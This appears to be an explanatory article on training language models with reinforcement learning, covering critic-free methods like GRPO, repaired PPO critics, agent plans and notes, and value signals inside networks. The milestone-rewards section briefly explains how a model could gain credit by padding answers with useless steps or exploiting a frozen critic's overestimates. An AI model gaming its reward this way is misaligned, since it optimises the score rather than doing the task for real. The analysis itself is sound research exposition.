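A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. In this stage, the state is all the text so far, and each new token is an action. An answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens, with a single reward at the end.

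Learned value functions, or critics, perform poorly on long chains of subgoals, and many developers have stopped using them. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that recent systems for reasoning and tool use are trained without a value network.

### Learning from a group of attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each answer *i* a reward $r_i$. Every token in that answer then gets the same credit:

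$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones. If one answer out of four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each token in the correct answer gets a credit of about 1.7, and each token in the wrong answers gets about −0.6.

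DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. The model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on easier word problems.

GRPO is a Monte Carlo method, so it has no chain of estimates along which errors could build up. It uses the group's average reward to estimate how well the model can expect to do on a question before it writes anything, but it never estimates the value of a half-finished answer. It calculates the average from fresh attempts each time and then discards it.

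As a result, every step in a wrong answer gets the same negative credit, even if nine steps were good and only one was bad. The good steps recover only because they appear more often in correct answers over many attempts. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to 0.6%. GRPO therefore relies on earlier training to make the model able to finish the chain occasionally, which an agent starting from an empty table can't do.

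### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for training without a critic. A language model's critic is usually another model of about the same size, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. And since usually only the last token gets a reward, it may be hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, adds that models often reconsider what they have written in long answers. They may later contradict an early statement, which makes it harder to predict the final reward from a partial answer.

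This last reason is weaker than the others. The correct value of a partial answer is an average over the ways the model might continue, including those in which it corrects a mistake. If the model recovers from a certain mistake 70% of the time, the value after that mistake is 0.7. The value is still meaningful when the model can revise its answer, but the critic has to account for how well this particular model corrects its own errors.

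DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO, the standard method with a critic, on MATH. PPO did considerably worse with λ at its usual setting of 0.95, but nearly matched GRPO with λ at 1.0. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that GRPO is more practical because PPO needs this tuning as well as a second model. That conclusion is about practicality, so it leaves open whether a well-trained critic would help.

### Repairing the critic

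*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to two faults in the critic's training.

Developers usually started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. Such a network tends to give an answer a low score for being unfinished. The score then rises as the answer goes on, and PPO credits each rise to the latest token. This bias adds up over the rest of the answer, so the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. The language model's answers became much shorter, and it stopped reasoning at length. Yuan and colleagues corrected this by first training the critic on the actual results of answers from a fixed model.

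The other fault was setting λ to 0.95. The reward at the end reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and tokens further back receive almost none of it, so the critic was learning mostly from its own estimates. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1.0 for training the critic and kept a lower value for training the policy.

The repaired method, VC-PPO, scored 48.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. In a test with shorter answers, plain PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. The advantage was largely confined to AIME, perhaps because most of the training data was mathematical. On graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, 49.4% against 48.8%.

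One comparison tests whether intermediate values are useful. When the policy's λ was also 1.0, the policy learned only from the final result, with the critic's estimate subtracted as a baseline, and scored 29.4%. At 0.99, the critic's ratings of later states also affected the credit each action received, and the score was 41.9%. This may also explain DeepSeek's result. Raising λ for both the critic and the policy probably helped PPO because the critic needed it, even though the policy would have done better with a slightly lower λ.

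Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, went further and adjusted the policy's λ to the length of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

For an answer of *l* = 100 tokens this gives 0.8, and for one of 10,000 tokens it gives 0.998, so the reward reaches much further back in a long answer. These are the scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Method | Critic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Yes | 5% |
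| DeepSeek's GRPO | No | 47% |
| DAPO, an improved group method | No | 50% |
| VAPO | Yes | 60% |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | Yes | 11% |
| VAPO with one λ for critic and policy | Yes | 33% |
| VAPO without adjusting λ for length | Yes | 45% |

A badly trained critic therefore did far worse than no critic. It is less clear how much of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes from the critic, because VAPO also used two techniques that do not depend on having one. It trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, and removing this lowered the score by six points. Sampling each question several times added another five.

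### A critic that reasons before it answers

An ordinary critic scores a partial answer in a single pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that one pass may not provide enough computation. Theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions need a long sequence of dependent calculations, which a network of fixed depth probably can't perform in one pass, however wide it is.

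Shan and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained critics of different sizes to predict how often it would succeed from a given partial answer. Critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights had nearly the same error, and the results varied a lot between runs. The test ruled out exploration and a changing policy as explanations, but it covered only mathematics and one policy.

The alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. It is instructed to consider how hard the problem is and look for progress or confusion in the partial answer. These critics were more accurate at every size, and larger ones did better.

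Shan and colleagues also asked both kinds of critic to pick the best of several possible next steps:

| Possible steps | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 13% | 20% | 33% |

The small action gaps described earlier would make this task hard, because two reasonable next steps often have similar chances of success. An ordinary critic that is right 60% of the time gives the policy only a weak signal about which step to prefer.

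The policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from two tests, and each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The critic improved much more than the policy did.

This critic resembles Skade's proposal more closely than any other trained system discussed so far. It reasons explicitly about how likely an unfinished piece of work is to succeed and expresses that likelihood as a number. But it recalculates the number each time, and training uses it instead of storing it for the agent to consult.

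The critic also needed experience of the policy it was evaluating, because mathematical ability was evidently not enough to predict what another model would do next. The trained critic, with 8 billion weights, had a mean squared error of 0.051. GPT-5, a much more capable model, had an error of 0.129 when given the same instructions and information.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Other 2026 results on learned critics are mixed. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), a critic-based method matched or beat a group method on mathematics while sampling only one answer per question. The critic, unlike the policy, could see the reference answer. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that GRPO was better on reasoning tasks with a single answer, while a light critic-based method was better on multi-turn agent tasks. The critic-based method fell well behind early in training because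 its critic hadn't yet learned much, so *Li²SAO* starts with group comparisons and switches to the critic later. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes extensive critic pretraining as essential.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the number of attempts used for each policy update.

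Both methods try to find the direction in which changing the policy's weights would increase the reward fastest. Wei and colleagues measure how close they get by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction, which is 1 if the two agree. On average it is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

where *B* is the batch size, ν measures how noisy the method is, and *c* is the best it could do with unlimited attempts. A critic typically lowers the noise, but its errors also lower *c*, and a larger batch reduces only the noise.

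For illustration, suppose GRPO has *c* = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 128 attempts per update, GRPO's cosine is 0.18 and PPO's is 0.27, so the critic helps. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 4,300 attempts, and with 16,384 attempts GRPO reaches 0.90 and PPO 0.78.

Longer attempts make GRPO noisier because a single reward is spread over more actions, most of which had little to do with the result. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's ν rose from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200. On Pendulum, a simpler task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook a PPO agent that relied heavily on its critic rose from 4 with 5 actions per attempt to 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200. PPO agents that relied less on their critics still outperformed GRPO on the longest version of HalfCheetah at the largest batch size tested.

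The experiment closest to practical work used language-model agents that typed commands into a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and got a reward only if the final result passed hidden tests. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at batch sizes of 128 and 512 attempts per update. PPO with a batch size of 128 also matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO took 18% to 29% less computing time.

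Wei and colleagues ran each terminal experiment only once, and their critics had access to the hidden tests, so the exact crossover points may not hold elsewhere. The pattern still fits both DeepSeek's experience and the later successes with critics. A critic makes better use of scarce attempts, but a developer who can run enough attempts can do without one. The number of attempts needed seems to grow with the length of the task, so critics may become more useful again as tasks get longer.

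All these methods use the critic only during training. Byrnes believes the brain has a separate network that rates its thoughts, but the finished model has no such network when it works for a user and only produces the next token.

### Plans, task lists and notes

A trained model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task may produce far more. The software around the model therefore often saves a plan or task list, marks what is done, and shows it to the model again. Progress notes preserve facts, such as which fix has already failed, in the same way.

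A written goal can be included in the model's input at every step, along with the reason for the current subgoal. This solves part of the problem that led Skade to propose stored estimates.

*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) tested the effect of written plans by comparing four versions of an agent that controls a robot. One had only basic instructions, one made a plan but didn't keep it, one kept its plan in a scratchpad, and one also had to make every action fit the plan. Keeping the plan brought the most consistent gains across language models. According to the paper, enforcing the plan was critical for finishing long navigation tasks reliably, and open-source models gained the most on these tasks.

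The enforced plan works like HIQL's upper policy, so the agent could follow it even if the plan didn't indicate how valuable each step was.

In other experiments, removing the plan or the notes did less damage. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) removed parts of a household agent one at a time. Without its planner, the agent's success rate fell by 3.8%. Without its memory of past events, it rose by 2.7%, though the agent took many more steps. The largest loss, 8.46%, came from removing the "critic", a supervisor that reviews the agent's work and catches mistakes, rather than a value function trained to predict reward. This result suggests that noticing a failed step can matter more than planning the steps well.

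*PRO-LONG* (2026) tested notes in agents that play games. Its main agent could search a complete log of past events by writing programs, and scored 41.2%. Removing its tools for writing and editing notes lowered the score by only 2.9 percentage points. A version without the log relied much more on its notes, and lost about four points when the experimenters cleared its workspace after every call. So an agent needs some record of past events, but it may not need to summarise them if it can search a complete log.

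A plan doesn't need constant revision either, at least on predictable tasks. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that chose one step at a time with agents that planned the whole task and replanned only when necessary. On tasks that required looking up and combining data, neither approach was consistently more accurate, but planning the whole task took far fewer tokens. According to the paper, step-by-step planning will probably remain better where the agent has to explore.

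These experiments added or removed plans, notes and supervision, but they didn't compare a plan that lists only subgoals with one that also states how much each subgoal is worth. They therefore can't settle the dispute between Skade and Byrnes. The order of a task list may reflect what is important, and a note such as "skip this if it takes more than an hour" contains a rough estimate of worth. But an agent can follow a list to the end without such information if every item is necessary.

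Estimates should matter more when the agent has to choose what to give up. An experiment could test this by giving two agents the same plan, adding an estimate of each item's usefulness for only one of them, and then cutting the time available or making a later step impossible. If the agent with the estimates did better, that would suggest they help in a way the plan alone can't. If it kept pursuing an item whose estimate was out of date, the experiment would also show a drawback of storing estimates.

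### Rewards for milestones

Language-model agents can also get rewards for intermediate steps during training. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that frequent rewards for milestones suit reinforcement learning on long web tasks. Agents that use websites often repeat the same useless actions or fail to identify the next milestone, and both open and commercial systems do sharply worse as tasks get longer.

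*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that rewards every reasoning step. A second model scores the steps, the method normalises the scores across the group, and each token's credit is the sum of the normalised scores from its step to the end. This formula has a weakness like that of the plain savings bonus. If every step has a normalised score of 0.5, the first step of a four-step answer gets a credit of 2 and the first step of a ten-step answer gets 5. The model being trained could therefore get more credit by adding plausible steps that bring it no closer to a solution.

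Shan and colleagues argue that a critic is safer than step rewards because it doesn't change what the model is trying to achieve. The sums show why. With no discounting, the credit for an action at step *t* when λ is 1 is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\left[r_{k+1} + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\right] = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_{k+1} - V(s_t)$$

provided the final state has a value of 0. All the values in the middle cancel, as they do with potential-based shaping. What remains is the actual reward minus a number that doesn't depend on the action, so even a bad critic can't change which policy is best. When λ is below 1, the later values don't cancel completely and the critic's mistakes can mislead the policy. PPO's collapse on long answers shows that this protection has limits in practice.

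*Unlocking the Critic* deliberately gives up the protection. It takes a critic from an ordinary training run, freezes it, corrects its scale, and uses its estimates as the only reward from then on. The paper claims that this method matches ordinary training with fewer resources. Because a frozen critic can't learn from later failures, its errors become part of the goal, and the policy is rewarded for finding answers that the critic overrates.

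### Choosing more than one token at a time

Milestone rewards shorten the wait for reward, but letting the model choose a whole sequence of actions at once shortens the chain itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning explores by varying single tokens, which rarely produces a new and useful course of action. In the earlier example of a lock with 20 decisions, imagine that an agent has learned four behaviours of ten steps each, and that two of them in the right order open the lock. If the agent chose among the four at random, it would succeed once in 16 attempts instead of once in a million.

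*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that models trained to predict sequences can learn multi-step behaviours. Its method, "internal RL", applies reinforcement learning to a controller that acts on the model's internal activity, rather than to individual tokens. The agent learned from sparse rewards in cases where standard training failed.

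This supports building long chains out of larger pieces, as the hierarchical methods for robots do. The reward can act directly on the choice of pieces, so a stored estimate of each piece's value isn't required. But it helps only if earlier training included behaviour from which the model could learn useful pieces.

### How long a task agents can finish

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail to carry it out, because small error rates compound over a long chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies long execution by giving a synthetic task to standard models and to "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Such tests help isolate execution, since a failure on real work could also come from poor planning or missing knowledge. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the success rate would fall predictably as the chain grew. A faster fall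 would mean that later steps are harder for the agent, perhaps because its earlier mistakes are still in the text it reads.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer and more realistic tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1", from January 2026, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, before a correction in March that lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described the figures it published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

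Sixteen hours of skilled work almost always involves a long series of subgoals, so these agents can pursue one. But the horizon measures how long the work takes a human, not how many steps the agent takes, and the agent still fails half the time on tasks of that length. The result also doesn't show whether the developers used a critic in training, or how much the agent's notes contributed.

### Signals of value inside the network

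A language model with no separate critic might still track how well it is doing. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to look for signs of this and reports a small set of "value neurons," whose activity predicts the expected reward from the current state, and "dopamine neurons," whose activity predicts the TD error at each step of reasoning. Many neuroscientists associate dopamine with such errors. The value neurons appeared in different models and datasets.

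A probe can find information that the model never uses to make a decision. A model that has written a clear, consistent proof is likely to be right, so any neuron that responds to consistency will also predict reward. The paper therefore also reports interventions on the value neurons, and concludes that they are specifically connected to reward.

If switching off some neurons makes a model's reasoning worse, the model needs them for something, but they may only track a feature of the text that happens to go with success. To show that they work as a value function, an experimenter would have to raise their signal while the model considers one approach and see whether it becomes more likely to choose that approach, or lower the signal and see whether it gives up and tries something else. Bush and colleagues did the equivalent for plans when they altered a Sokoban agent's memory and it took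 the other route. Such evidence would be much stronger than a correlation with reward or a general loss of ability.

### What a policy can contain without a critic

Success with GRPO shows that a model can learn to complete long chains of subgoals without a separate network to estimate the value of each step, as long as the model already succeeds occasionally and can attempt the same task many times.

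Nor does training without a critic produce a policy without values. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, with a weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this arrangement, π\*, has a known form. For two actions *a* and *b* in the same state,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{\,[Q(a) - Q(b)]/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and *Q* is the total future reward to expect after an action, less any later penalties. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. At that setting, if two next steps were equally probable before training and one raises the expected reward by 0.1 more than the other, the best policy makes it about 12 times as probable.

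The policy's probabilities therefore encode the difference in instrumental value, and an observer could calculate it by comparing the model before and after training. GRPO's normalised rewards would change the figures, and real training stops short of the best policy. Yuan and colleagues left out the penalty. Without it, the best policy always takes the best action, so an observer could tell from its choices which action is better but not by how much.

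These values are implicit in the same sense as a critic's, but the calculation doesn't show that the model estimates a value before it chooses, because a model that had only learned the habit of taking the better step would have the same probabilities. A version of the outcome devaluation test used on animals could tell the two apart. The experimenter would state in the text that a familiar step no longer leads to its usual result, then check whether the model still takes it.
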